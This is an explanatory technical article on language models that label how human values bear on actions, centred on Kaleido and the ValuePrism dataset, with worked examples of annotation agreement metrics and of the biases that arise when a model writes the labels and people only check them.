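# Language models that judge whether an action supports or opposes a value in a given situation

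## What it means for an action to support or oppose a value

Some language models take a short description of an action and judge how human values bear on it. Given "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", such a model should judge that honesty is relevant and counts against the lie, that the friend's well-being is relevant and counts in favour of it, and that economic well-being is irrelevant. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce Kaleido, a model that makes such judgments, and ValuePrism, the dataset used to train it. The paper starts from value pluralism, the view that several values can all be correct and still conflict. Listing the values on each side preserves the conflict that makes the question hard, which a system loses if it learns only the majority's verdict on the lie. Researchers who study political language work on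 a related problem, identifying which values a news article or a manifesto appeals to.

The judgment is a function with two inputs. It takes a situation s and a value v, and returns a relevance r and a valence d:

J(s, v) = (r, d)

Relevance is whether, or how strongly, the value bears on the situation. A model can give it as yes or no, or as a number between 0 and 1. Valence is the direction in which a relevant value points: it supports the action, opposes it, or could do either, depending on details that the description leaves out. (That honesty "opposes" the lie is shorthand. A person who cares about honesty has a reason not to tell it.)

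A single score of +1 for support, −1 for opposition and 0 for everything else cannot distinguish a relevant value with mixed valence from an irrelevant one. For the situation "gambling with my boss", Kaleido lists autonomy as relevant but gives its valence as "either", which seems right because placing a bet is a free choice, but an invitation from one's boss can be hard to refuse. On the single scale, autonomy would get the same 0 as the protection of wildlife, which is irrelevant here. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) avoids this by using four labels for the values in a piece of advice: +1 if the advice encourages the value, −1 if it discourages it, 0 if it discusses the value neutrally, and a separate symbol if the value does not come up. For some of its metrics, however, the paper merges the last two labels and loses the distinction. Errors in relevance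 and valence also differ. A model may omit honesty from the values relevant to a lie, or it may include honesty but mark it as a reason to lie, which reverses its valence.

Schwartz (2022), the psychologist behind the most widely used list of values in this field, writes that values influence action when they are relevant in the context and important to the actor. J accounts for relevance, which depends on the situation, but it leaves out importance because it has no input for the person. Two people can agree that honesty opposes the lie and that the friend's well-being supports it, and still act differently because they rank the two values differently. So a disagreement about what to do doesn't by itself show that people disagree about relevance or valence.

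### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose someone writes online: "I told her the haircut looked great, because I couldn't stand to see her cry." The lie opposes honesty and supports care for the friend's feelings. The text, however, appeals only to care for the friend and never mentions honesty. The writer may still value honesty and feel bad about lying, so neither the action nor the wording shows whether they hold that value. A language model that labels all of this correctly may or may not endorse honesty itself, in the sense of recommending the truth when a user asks for advice.

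ValuePrism labels actions, regardless of who describes them or in what tone, whereas ValueEval, a series of shared tasks (competitions in which teams build systems for the same labelled data), labels texts. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes the data for the 2023 edition, which consists of 9,324 arguments, each annotated by three crowdworkers for 54 values. In the 2024 edition, described on Touché's task page *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), systems must find the values that a sentence refers to, then decide whether the sentence presents each one as attained (fulfilled, or to be fulfilled) or constrained (thwarted).

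The labels "attained" and "constrained" differ from "support" and "oppose", though they look similar. The sentence "Burglaries in the city doubled last year" refers to security and presents it as constrained. Its author may well be appealing to security to argue for something, such as more police, but the sentence itself does not propose an action, so valence does not apply.

Psychologists have long measured which values a person holds, mostly with questionnaires. For *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) surveyed 6,059 people in ten countries. Respondents read 57 one-sentence descriptions of a person's goals or wishes, three for each of 19 values, and rated how similar the person described was to themselves. The researchers inferred each respondent's values from these ratings.

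Rakshit and colleagues study which values a model endorses. They asked models to mark, for each of ten values, whether they would encourage it, discourage it or stay neutral when advising a user, and then checked which values the models' actual advice encouraged. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4o scored about 0.45, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. If a model's stated values predict its own advice this poorly, its skill at labelling other people's actions is even weaker evidence of what it will recommend. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, explicitly separate recognition from endorsement. They treat recognising the values that someone else expressed as a classification problem and exclude the model's own dispositions.

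### Fixed lists and open vocabularies

J also requires a set of values as input. ValueEval uses Schwartz's fixed list. He defines values as desirable goals that motivate action and apply across specific actions and situations, which distinguishes them from norms and attitudes. The original list has ten values, and Schwartz and colleagues later divided the same range into 19 narrower ones.

| Ten-value version | Core goal | Refined version |
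| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (public image) |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
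| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Tradition; humility |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, so universalism, at the bottom, sits next to self-direction, at the top. Neighbouring values are compatible and distant ones tend to conflict. Defying authority, for instance, expresses both self-direction and stimulation but clashes with conformity, on the far side of the circle. The circle has two main oppositions: openness to change against conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) against self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). This helps in judging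 valence, because an action that supports one value will probably oppose some of those across from it, though Schwartz and colleagues caution that the values directly opposite each other in the diagram are not necessarily the ones in sharpest conflict.

The circle of values is a continuum, and the boundaries between values are partly a matter of convenience, which makes labelling difficult. In Touché's definitions, benefits to family and friends fall under "benevolence: caring", and benefits to any wider social group fall under "universalism: concern". Many sentences about neighbours or colleagues could fit either label.

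Sorensen and colleagues instead chose an open vocabulary, in which any short phrase can be an entry, and sorted the entries into values, rights and duties. They define values as intrinsic goods or ideals that people pursue or cherish, such as happiness or justice. Duties are moral obligations that individuals owe to others or to society. They give a person reasons to act whether or not the person wants to, and breaking them may justify blame. Rights are entitlements or claims that individuals have against others or society, usually on moral or legal grounds. Some rights are positive, like the right to education, and some are negative, like the right not to be harmed. For the white lie, one might list three entries that oppose it: honesty as a value, the speaker's duty to be truthful with friends, and the friend's right to an honest answer.

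The white lie also exposes a weakness of the fixed list. Honesty is not a Schwartz value in its own right. It is one of the items that an older questionnaire used to measure benevolence, and Schwartz and colleagues found that it clusters there with the items about caring for others. Concern for a friend's well-being is benevolence: caring as well. Both sides of the dilemma land in the same box, and the conflict disappears from view. (An annotator might rescue it by filing honesty under dependability, which covers being trustworthy, but that is a stretch.)

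An open vocabulary distinguishes the two, but its entries overlap. For "driving at the maximum speed of the road", Kaleido returns safety, the right to safety, and the right to life and physical integrity, and labels the action as opposing all three. These entries describe roughly one concern, so a count of entries would include it three times.

### Why a table of actions and values is not enough

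The same type of action can support a value in one situation and oppose it in another. Suppose the friend asks instead whether a mole on her arm looks worrying, and it does. A reassuring lie would still spare her feelings for the afternoon, but it would now oppose her well-being, and health, which was irrelevant to the haircut, becomes perhaps the most relevant value. A table of action types and values therefore can't replace a model. One could add a row for "lying about a health risk", but every further circumstance that makes a difference would require more rows, and each independent yes-or-no fact would double the number of cases.

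Earlier systems tried to manage this growth by listing the relevant facts in advance. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot for the care of elderly people that chooses among six actions, such as charging its battery, reminding a patient to take medication, or notifying an overseer. It represents the world as ten yes-or-no perceptions ("low battery", "refused medication" and so on), which allow at most 1,024 combinations. A decision tree, built from examples that the project's ethicist supplied, uses these perceptions to score every action on each of seven duties, from −2 (strongly violates it) to +2 (strongly satisfies it).

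In one situation, it is time for the patient's medication, the robot has given its reminder, the patient has refused, and the robot's battery is full. Charging scores +1 on the duty to stay ready for work, −1 on minimising harm to the patient, −1 on doing the patient good, and 0 on the other four duties. Warning the patient that the robot will notify an overseer scores +1 on minimising harm, −1 on doing good and −1 on respecting autonomy. The system ranks the actions by applying ten clauses to the differences between their scores on each duty. A learning program derived these clauses from ethicists' verdicts on pairs of actions. One clause ranks an action above another if it scores at least 1 higher on minimising harm and not too much lower on three other duties, whatever the scores on readiness and autonomy. Warning scores 2 higher than charging on minimising harm and meets the other conditions,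 so the system ranks it above charging.

The scores change with circumstances. When the battery is low, charging goes from +1 to +2 on readiness. Because each score is a single number, a 0 can mean either that a duty has no bearing on the action or that the considerations cancel out. The agent also cannot handle a fact that its designers did not list. Liao and colleagues consider a robot whose sensors report "low battery" and "fully charged" at once. To resolve the contradiction, they had to add an eleventh perception, "battery abnormal", and a rule that a full reading excludes a low one only if the battery is normal.

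A language model reads free text, so nobody has to list the relevant facts beforehand. A detail such as "when the mole looks worrying" can simply be added to the description. However, no ethicist vouches for each score, and the wording can mislead. Kaleido, for example, labels law-abiding behaviour as opposing driving at the maximum speed of the road. That label is wrong if "maximum speed" means the posted limit, since the driver is breaking no law, but fine if it means as fast as the road physically allows. Because the description allows both readings, "either" would have been the safer answer.

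### Measures of accuracy and agreement

Researchers score these judgments either by comparing a model's answers with reference labels or by measuring how much several judges agree with one another. Reference labels are the answers researchers have decided to count as correct, and they may come from people, another model, or both. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example of agreement in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree that 6 are abnormal and 11 are normal, and only the second doctor calls the other 3 abnormal. Their raw agreement is therefore 17 out of 20, or 85%. The calculation is the same when two judges decide whether honesty is relevant to a situation.

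The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds). If the second doctor's answers are treated as correct, the first doctor has a precision of 6/6 and a recall of 6/9, which gives an F1 of 0.80. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each value, with rare values counting as much as common ones. A model that scores 0.6 on a common value and 0.2 on a rare one has a macro F1 of 0.4 across the two.

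Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what would be expected by chance. The two doctors agree on 85% of cases, but they would agree on 52% by chance, given how often each says "abnormal", so kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Rakshit and colleagues report a kappa of 0.75 between two human annotators on which values are present in a text, and 0.81 when the labels also include the stance towards each value.

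Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from pooling everyone's labels. Here that is 1 − 0.15/0.48, again about 0.69. Alpha can handle any number of annotators and missing labels, which suits crowdsourced data. By a common convention in the social sciences, data with an alpha of 0.80 or more are considered reliable, and data with an alpha between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions.

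Correcting for chance matters a great deal for values because most values are absent from most texts. In the ValueEval'24 data, Yeste and Rosso count 0.58 labels per sentence across 19 values, so the average value appears in about 3 sentences out of 100. If two annotators each marked a value in 3 sentences out of 100, but never in the same sentence, their raw agreement would be 94%, while their F1 would be 0 and their kappa slightly below 0.

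Relevance scores are often graded, and a rank correlation is more informative for such scores. Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). If people rank four values 1, 2, 3, 4 by relevance and a model swaps the top two, the correlation is 0.8. The correlation ignores the size of the scores, so a model that rates every value above 0.9 can still get a 1 if the order is right.

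## How the datasets of situations, values and labels are made

Researchers get labels for this task from people or, increasingly, from large language models, whose answers people then check. Models are much cheaper, but how much anyone can trust their labels depends on what the checkers saw and which question they answered, both of which vary a lot between datasets.

### ValueNet: labels from crowdworkers

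Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) made *ValueNet* to help build chatbots that take a speaker's values into account. Each of its 21,374 examples pairs a one-sentence scenario with one of the ten Schwartz values and a label. The scenarios come from Social-Chemistry-101, a corpus about everyday social norms, which the researchers searched for words from Schwartz's definition of each value and for related words. A search like this tends to miss scenarios that bear on a value without naming it, such as "Telling her the haircut looked great", which contains no obvious keyword for honesty or care.

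Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a scenario with the definition of the value and answered "yes", "no" or "unrelated", which the researchers converted to +1, −1 and 0. A score of −1 means that the scenario hinders or threatens what the value aims at, so people who care about the value have a reason to dislike the scenario. The action may still be right all things considered, and the person in the scenario may still hold the value, as in the example of the lie about the haircut. Qiu and colleagues don't clearly separate a scenario's score from the speaker's values when they treat their model's scores as a profile of the speaker, so that "I miss mom" implies that the speaker values benevolence.

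Four workers labelled each scenario, and they often disagreed. Their raw agreement was 64.9%, and Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) was 0.48. The main version of the dataset keeps only the scenarios on which at least three of the four agreed. This makes the labels cleaner, but models trained on them learn from few of the cases that divide people.

The labels also have no counterpart to "either". A worker who thinks the answer depends on the details still has to choose one of the three options. In an "augmented" version of the dataset, the researchers make this worse by relabeling scenarios with less agreement as "unrelated". If two workers answer yes and two answer no, the scenario gets the same 0 as one that all four consider irrelevant, so the label again fails to distinguish mixed valence from irrelevance. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that single sentences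 leave out context and that the labels represent English-speaking cultures in North America.

### ValuePrism: labels from GPT-4

Sorensen and colleagues wanted several values for each situation, not restricted to a fixed list. Such lists are harder to get from crowdworkers than yes-or-no answers, and would have cost too much at the scale they planned. They also found that they could write more accurate lists than GPT-4, but that GPT-4's were often broader. So they had GPT-4 write the labels and trained Kaleido on them. This is distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher).

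The situations came from the public demo of Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts on actions that users type in. Between 2021 and 2023, users submitted 1.3 million situations. Sorensen and colleagues used Flan-T5, a smaller language model, to discard entries that did not describe an action or had nothing to do with morality, and they removed questions with a keyword filter. Much of the material was toxic or sexually explicit, so they cut its share to 5%. This left 31,000 situations.

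From May to July 2023, GPT-4 received each situation with definitions of values, rights and duties. It had to list every value, right and duty that people might consider relevant, even if some conflicted. For each one, it had to write a rationale of one to three sentences and give a valence ("supports", "opposes" or "either"). If nothing was relevant, it could answer "N/A".

This produced 218,000 entries, about seven per situation, made up of 97,700 values, 71,600 duties and 49,000 rights. The run cost $1,043.80, or about half a cent per entry. On average, each of the 4,200 distinct values appears 23 times, and each of the 12,800 distinct duties appears between five and six times.

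Here is the full entry for "Going 50 mph over the speed limit to get my wife to a hospital", with the rationales shortened:

| Type | Entry | Rationale | Valence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | Safety | Speeding raises the risk of an accident | Opposes |
| Value | Well-being | The wife may need urgent care | Supports |
| Value | Respect for the law | Life in society involves obeying traffic laws | Opposes |
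| Right | Right to access healthcare | The wife has a right to timely treatment | Supports |
| Right | Right to safety | Other people have a right not to be endangered | Opposes |
| Duty | Duty to protect one's family | Spouses must look after each other's safety and health | Supports |
| Duty | Duty to obey the law | Citizens must keep to the speed limit | Opposes |
| Duty | Duty to drive responsibly | Drivers must respect the safety of others | Opposes |

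The entry captures the conflict well, but some of its values overlap, as one would expect from an open vocabulary. Safety appears three times in slightly different forms, and the law twice. The description doesn't mention whether the wife is ill, and she might work at the hospital and be late for her shift. GPT-4 wrote in the rationale only that she "may" need urgent care, but still chose the label "supports". The description "Using your friend's coupon for a purchase" also leaves out whether the friend agreed, and in that case GPT-4 labelled honesty "either". So whether an entry gets "supports" or "either" depends partly on whether GPT-4 filled in a missing detail.

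Each entry gives one training example for valence. For relevance, a model can't learn to recognise irrelevant values without examples of them, but GPT-4 listed only what it judged relevant. Sorensen and colleagues therefore treated the entries listed for each situation as relevant and used entries from other situations as irrelevant examples. Punctuality, for instance, counts as irrelevant to "Making dinner that I like but nobody else does". This produced 437,000 relevance examples, about half of them positive.

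In this data, a value counts as relevant to a situation only if GPT-4 listed it there, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. A borrowed entry can therefore be relevant but labeled irrelevant. For example, "Duty to protect others" is missing from the table above, so if the sampling paired it with the speeding husband or wife, the pair would count as irrelevant, even though the duty is very close to entries that GPT-4 did list. Most borrowed entries will be much less relevant, like punctuality for the dinner, which makes them easier to reject than the borderline values that people would argue about. The equal split between relevant and irrelevant pairs is also artificial, because nearly all of ValuePrism's roughly 21,600 distinct entries are irrelevant to any given situation. A score of 0.5 from a model trained on this mixture therefore doesn't mean that a value picked at random has an even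 chance of being relevant.

### What approving a label shows

To check GPT-4's output, Sorensen and colleagues had three crowdworkers review each of about 3,000 situations, 10% of the data. This cost $4,680, more than four times as much as generating the dataset. The workers saw each entry with its rationale and valence, and answered yes or no to whether the entry was good (relevant, sensible and reasonable) and whether the valence was correct. All three workers accepted 91% of the entries and 87% of the valences.

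These rates are high, but they are about what chance agreement would produce. Individual workers accepted 97% of the entries. If three workers each said yes 97% of the time regardless of the entry, all three would say yes in 0.97³, or 91%, of cases, the same as the observed figure. For valence, the individual rate was 95%, and 0.95³ is 86%, compared with 87% observed. When one worker rejected an entry, the others were hardly more likely to reject it than any other entry, so Fleiss' kappa was only 0.04 for the entries and 0.12 for the valences. Sorensen and colleagues correctly point out that kappa is known to be low when nearly all the labels are the same. Still, with so little agreement about which entries to reject, the check gives a rough rate of bad entries without showing which ones are bad.

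The question was also lenient, which made "no" answers rare. The instructions told workers to consider whether someone else could find the reasoning reasonable, even if they disagreed with it. This suits a dataset about value pluralism, since someone who doesn't care about tradition can still see that it is relevant to a wedding.

Suppose a worker sees the label "well-being: supports" for the drive to the hospital and approves it. The same worker might have approved "well-being: either" if GPT-4 had chosen that label. If asked to list the relevant values without suggestions, they might have left out well-being or put it first. A high approval rate is therefore decent evidence that few of the labels are indefensible, but weak evidence that people would have chosen these labels themselves, and it doesn't show which values people consider most important.

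The check for omissions has a similar problem. Workers could tick a box and write in a missing value, right or duty, and they did so 0.35% of the time. That rate may be low because ticking the box meant extra work and a plausible list makes it hard to think of what is missing. A separate study asked 612 demographically varied people directly whether a perspective was missing. They said yes 30% of the time, though many gave no details.

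Seeing a model's answer can also change the label a person chooses. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 annotators label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Those who saw suggestions were no faster but felt more confident. They largely adopted the suggestions, which shifted the overall distribution of labels. When Schroeder and colleagues used these assisted labels as the reference, the models' measured performance rose significantly, although the models' answers hadn't changed.

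The effect occurs even in grammar, where the answers are more settled than in ethics. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) found that annotators who corrected the output of a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, were biased towards that output, which made the parser look more accurate than it was. The workers who checked ValuePrism were grading entries, which is slightly different from labelling with a program's suggestions, so the effect probably had the same direction there but may have differed in size.

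*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) provides an example of independent labelling. Two models had agreed on a main Schwartz value for each of 1,000 short texts in Russian. Twelve people then labelled the texts, two per text, seeing only the text and the list of ten values. At least one of the two chose the models' label for 95.0% of the texts, but both did for only 61.1%. A paper could report either number as "human support" for the labels, so the choice matters a lot.

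The lower number is less damning than it looks. The two people agreed with each other on only 62.4% of the texts, or 624. On 611 of those they had also agreed with the models, which leaves just 13 texts where both people chose the same alternative. So people seldom united against the models' label, and most of the shortfall comes from people disagreeing with one another. (Both features of the design matter here. People had to pick a single value even if a text expressed several, which lowers agreement, and requiring two models to agree beforehand probably removed some of the hardest texts.)

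A stricter question can lower approval even when people see the proposed answer. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards an organisation's values, showed 20 scenarios, each with an assigned value, to two people who work in mid-sized and large organisations. They judged whether the value was relevant to the central decision, meaning that applying it would help to distinguish or evaluate the available actions. Both said yes for 14 of the 20 (70%). They agreed on 15, but given how often each said yes, kappa is only about 0.14. Twenty scenarios are too few to pin down a rate, and they differ from ValuePrism's. Still, the gap between 70% from two people and 91% from three suggests that the wording of the question accounts for part of ValuePrism's high score.

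### Bread, bears and a single teacher

ValuePrism's situations come from what people typed into a moral-judgment demo, and many look like attempts to test it. When Sorensen and colleagues grouped similar situations, the largest group contained 732 about stealing bread to relieve hunger. The next largest had 81 about giving to charity. Smaller groups were about killing or saving mosquitoes (77), killing a bear (68) and the trolley problem (68). Hundreds of variations on one theme are useful for studying how a small change in wording affects a judgment, but they are a poor sample of the decisions people face.

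The repetition also affects testing. Sorensen and colleagues split the data by situation, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. If the split was random, the training data contains around 590 of the bread situations and the test data around 70. A model can do well on those 70 by repeating what GPT-4 wrote about bread in the training data, so a good test score may overstate how well the model would handle an unfamiliar subject.

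ValuePrism's vocabulary is broad. Sorensen and colleagues extracted 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found a match in the dataset for all but one, the right to be free from arbitrary interference with privacy, home and reputation. Even this one is partly covered, since "right to privacy" appears in the entry on declaring one's income to the tax authorities. But a match shows only that a right occurs somewhere in the dataset, and GPT-4 could still have left it out of situations where it mattered.

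A more serious limitation is that every label came from one model in 2023. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) had several models rate the same texts for the same value on a scale from −10 to 10, and reports that the sign flipped between models at a rate of 48%. Some of these flips will be trivial, such as +1 against −1 for a text that barely concerns the value. However, the average gap between the highest and lowest rating of a text was 7.1 points, so many disagreements were substantial. ValuePrism's three coarse labels are probably more stable than a 21-point scale, but a different model would surely have produced a somewhat different dataset.

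This matters most when models are scored against ValuePrism's test data. The score then measures how closely a model reproduces GPT-4's answers from mid-2023, so a newer model loses points even when it has good reasons to disagree with GPT-4. Sorensen and colleagues don't plan to update the dataset.

### How newer datasets get their labels

One response to unstable ratings is to ask models for comparisons instead. Kim and colleagues took 10,000 texts for each value, partly from ValueNet and ValuePrism, and had models judge which of two texts expresses the value more strongly. They then fitted a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each text i a latent strength θᵢ. For a pair of texts, the probability that i ranks above j is

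P(i above j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

If θᵢ is 1 higher than θⱼ, text i should win about 73% of the time. The researchers find the strengths that make the observed rankings most likely, then rescale them to run from −10 to 10.

With rankings, the rate of sign flips between models fell from 48% to 29%, and agreement with ValueNet's human labels on whether a text is positive or negative rose from 82.5% to 86.8%. However, comparisons can show only that one text supports honesty more than another, not where support ends and opposition begins, because adding the same constant to every θ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. That boundary depends on the rescaling and on the mix of texts, which is presumably one reason Kim and colleagues balanced positive and negative examples.

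People played only a small part in producing these scores. A panel of seven models looked for implausible ones, and a person reviewed a text only if at least two models had flagged it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts*, likewise had people verify only 9% of their 168,061 labels and settled the rest through agreement among models or automated checks. Sending people the difficult cases is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it misses mistakes that all the models share, because nobody checks the cases where the models agree.

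*ValuePilot* (2025) is more exposed to this problem. GPT-4 writes ten possible actions for each scenario and scores each action from −1 to +1 on every value. It then infers the values again in a separate session, without the original prompt, before people review the data. The repetition catches random errors but would not catch a systematic bias in GPT-4. As in ValueNet, a score near 0 can mean neutral or irrelevant.

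Some datasets have no explicit valence labels. In *RobotValues* (2026), each of 8,707 images shows a household robot that must choose between actions, and each action is labelled with the value it prioritises, such as protecting an item meant for someone with an allergy. GPT-5.4-mini then maps these descriptions to Schwartz values. The labels only imply what an action sacrifices, through the value attached to the alternative, and the action may well sacrifice other things that neither label covers.

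People played a larger part in making *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025). It starts from 345 human-written, high-stakes dilemmas, which are much longer than ValuePrism's one-line situations. GPT-4o drafted reasons for and against an action in each dilemma, and eight students revised them. GPT-4o then turned the reasons into descriptions of a character who, for instance, cares about both sides but puts one first. Three students who didn't know the intended answers judged whether the character would find the action acceptable. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.985.

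The agreement is nearly perfect partly because the description spells out what the character cares about. The students had to read carefully, but they didn't have to decide for themselves which values mattered. The result shows that the descriptions are clear, but not that people would agree on the values at stake if they had only the dilemma.

*MAVEN* (2026) comes closer to testing that kind of agreement. Its benchmark scores images with accompanying text on six societal values, including peace, justice and democracy. Annotators mark more specific indicators under each value as supported, opposed or irrelevant. Models proposed the benchmark's labels and people verified them, much as with ValuePrism, but eight annotators also scored 600 items without seeing the models' labels. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.757 to 0.878 across the six values, far above the 0.48 for ValueNet. A detailed rubric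 probably explains some of the difference. These kappas measure only how well the annotators agreed with one another, and they could agree closely on scores that differ from the benchmark's labels.

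## Generating candidate values and scoring their relevance

To judge a new situation, a model first has to generate values that might be relevant and then identify which ones are. Kaleido learned both steps from ValuePrism, a dataset of values, rights and duties that GPT-4 wrote. Sorensen and colleagues trained Kaleido in five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and use the 3-billion-parameter version by default.

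### One model, four tasks

Kaleido is a fine-tuned version of Flan-T5, a family of open language models that take one text as input and produce another as output. Sorensen and colleagues turned ValuePrism into 874,000 training examples, 349,000 of them for relevance and about 175,000 for each of the other three tasks. The input begins with the name of the task, followed by the action and, in every task except generation, by an entry (a value, right or duty). For the action "Allow cats to kill mice", the tasks look like this:

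| Task | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | The action | Duty to protect vulnerable beings |
| Relevance | The action and this duty | Yes (the alternative is No) |
| Valence | The action and this duty | Opposes (the alternatives are Supports and Either) |
| Explanation | The action and this duty | A sentence on how allowing it neglects the duty to prevent harm to the mice |

The explanation is a separate output, and neither the relevance answer nor the valence depends on it. A sensible explanation is therefore not evidence of why the model labeled an entry relevant.

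For generation, each training example has a single entry as its answer, although GPT-4 listed about seven per situation. The same action therefore appears in several examples with different correct answers, and the model learns to spread its probability over them. If GPT-4 listed seven entries for an action, a model that predicted the data perfectly would give each a probability of about 1/7. This allows the system to produce many candidates at once.

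Training the default version took 19 hours on two data-centre GPUs. Combining the tasks in one model improved results on all of them except relevance, where a model trained on that task alone was slightly more accurate (88.7% on test pairs, against 88.4%).

### From 100 candidates to a short list

The full system wraps the model in an algorithm that generates far too many entries and then removes most of them:

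1. Generate 100 candidates by beam search, which builds phrases piece by piece and keeps the 100 most probable partial phrases at each step.
2. Ask the model whether each candidate is relevant, and take the probability of "yes" against "no" as its relevance score.
3. Sort the candidates from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Go down the list and drop any candidate whose score is below a threshold. Values, rights and duties have separate thresholds.
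5. Compare each remaining candidate with the entries of the same type that the system has already accepted. Drop it if it shares too many words with one of them, or if their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) are too similar.

For "Biking to work instead of driving", the code that Sorensen and colleagues released gives this result:

| Type | Entry | Relevance score |
| --- | --- | --- |
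| Duty | Duty to be environmentally responsible | 1.00 |
| Right | Right to choose one's mode of transportation | 1.00 |
| Value | Environmental sustainability | 0.99 |
| Value | Health and fitness | 0.99 |
| Right | Right to a clean environment | 0.99 |
| Duty | Duty to obey traffic laws | 0.99 |
| Value | Convenience | 0.98 |
| Duty | Duty to promote health | 0.98 |

Suppose the 100 candidates also included "environmental responsibility", scored just below "environmental sustainability". The two phrases share one of their two words and mean nearly the same thing, so the system would probably drop "environmental responsibility". It sorts the candidates by score before removing near-duplicates, so it keeps the higher-scoring one. When scores are this close, though, a difference in the third decimal place can determine which one it keeps.

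Kaleido compares entries only with others of the same type, which explains much of the repetition in its lists. Three of the eight entries for biking are about the environment and two are about health, and they remain because they are spread across values, rights and duties. For "High-fiving someone because their dog passed away", the system returns "Compassion" twice, once as a value and once as a duty.

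The biking list also omits the cyclist's own safety, which many people would probably bring up. The output alone doesn't show whether the model failed to generate this value or the filter removed it. If the model never generated it, changing the thresholds wouldn't add it.

Beam search already ranks the candidates by probability, but that probability depends partly on how a concern is worded. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so longer phrases tend to get lower probabilities. When a concern has several common names, such as "safety", "public safety" and "road safety", its probability is split among them. The relevance question avoids both problems because the model answers it for one entry at a time.

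Scoring every entry in ValuePrism, without generating candidates first, would let through far too many. The default model misclassifies about 12% of the test pairs. If it is wrong equally often about relevant and irrelevant entries, about 2,500 of ValuePrism's 21,600 distinct entries would pass a cut-off of 0.5 for any given action. Some of these would be relevant, but the list would be too long to be useful. Generating candidates first leaves a shorter list to filter by score.

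### What the thresholds trade off

A higher relevance threshold gives a shorter list, usually with higher precision and lower recall. Suppose GPT-4 listed seven entries for a situation. A strict setting returns five entries, four of which match GPT-4's, so precision is 4/5 and recall is 4/7. A loose setting returns eleven, six of which match, so precision falls to 6/11 and recall rises to 6/7. The F1-score is 0.67 in both cases. The loose setting is better for someone who wants to miss as little as possible, but someone who has to read hundreds of lists may well prefer the strict one.

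Sorensen and colleagues set the thresholds by a random search for the settings that maximise an F1-score on validation data. Their score counts shared sequences of words instead of whole matching entries, but it still uses GPT-4's list as the reference. If Kaleido adds a good entry that GPT-4 left out, it counts as an error. The default thresholds are therefore the ones that best reproduce GPT-4's lists, including roughly their length, and were not tuned to what people consider relevant.

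### The comparison with GPT-4

Sorensen and colleagues had crowdworkers compare the lists with GPT-4's for 200 test situations, with two workers per comparison. The workers saw only the entries, without explanations or valences. They chose which list was more accurate (fewer mistakes, or a higher share of relevant entries), which covered more of the important considerations, and which they preferred overall. In the table, 50% means a tie with GPT-4, which listed 7.0 entries on average.

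| System | Overall | Coverage | Accuracy | Entries per list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaleido 11B | 58.3% | 71.1% | 62.5% | 8.3 |
| Kaleido 3B (default) | 55.5% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 8.2 |
| Kaleido 770M | 57.9% | 67.3% | 60.8% | 8.2 |
| Kaleido 220M | 44.9% | 59.0% | 50.8% | 8.1 |
| Kaleido 60M | 32.0% | 53.0% | 37.1% | 8.5 |
| 3B, longer lists | 58.0% | 86.1% | 69.0% | 11.1 |
| 3B, shorter lists | 39.0% | 27.4% | 32.4% | 5.0 |
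| 3B without relevance scores | 51.9% | 81.4% | 64.3% | 11.2 |
| 3B without removal of duplicates | 50.0% | 60.5% | 52.9% | 8.2 |
| 3B trained to write the list in one pass | 42.5% | 37.9% | 40.0% | 6.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.5% | 49.0% | 39.8% | 8.0 |

The three largest versions of Kaleido beat GPT-4, which wrote their training data, on all three questions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a smaller model can become a strong specialist when it learns from so many examples, and that the relevance score acts as a critic that GPT-4 lacked. The overall margins are small, however. Each rate is based on about 400 judgments, so its standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. The default version's 55.5% is only just distinguishable from a tie, and the order of the three largest versions could easily be due to chance. The results are also from 2023 and don't show how Kaleido would compare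 with a current general-purpose model.

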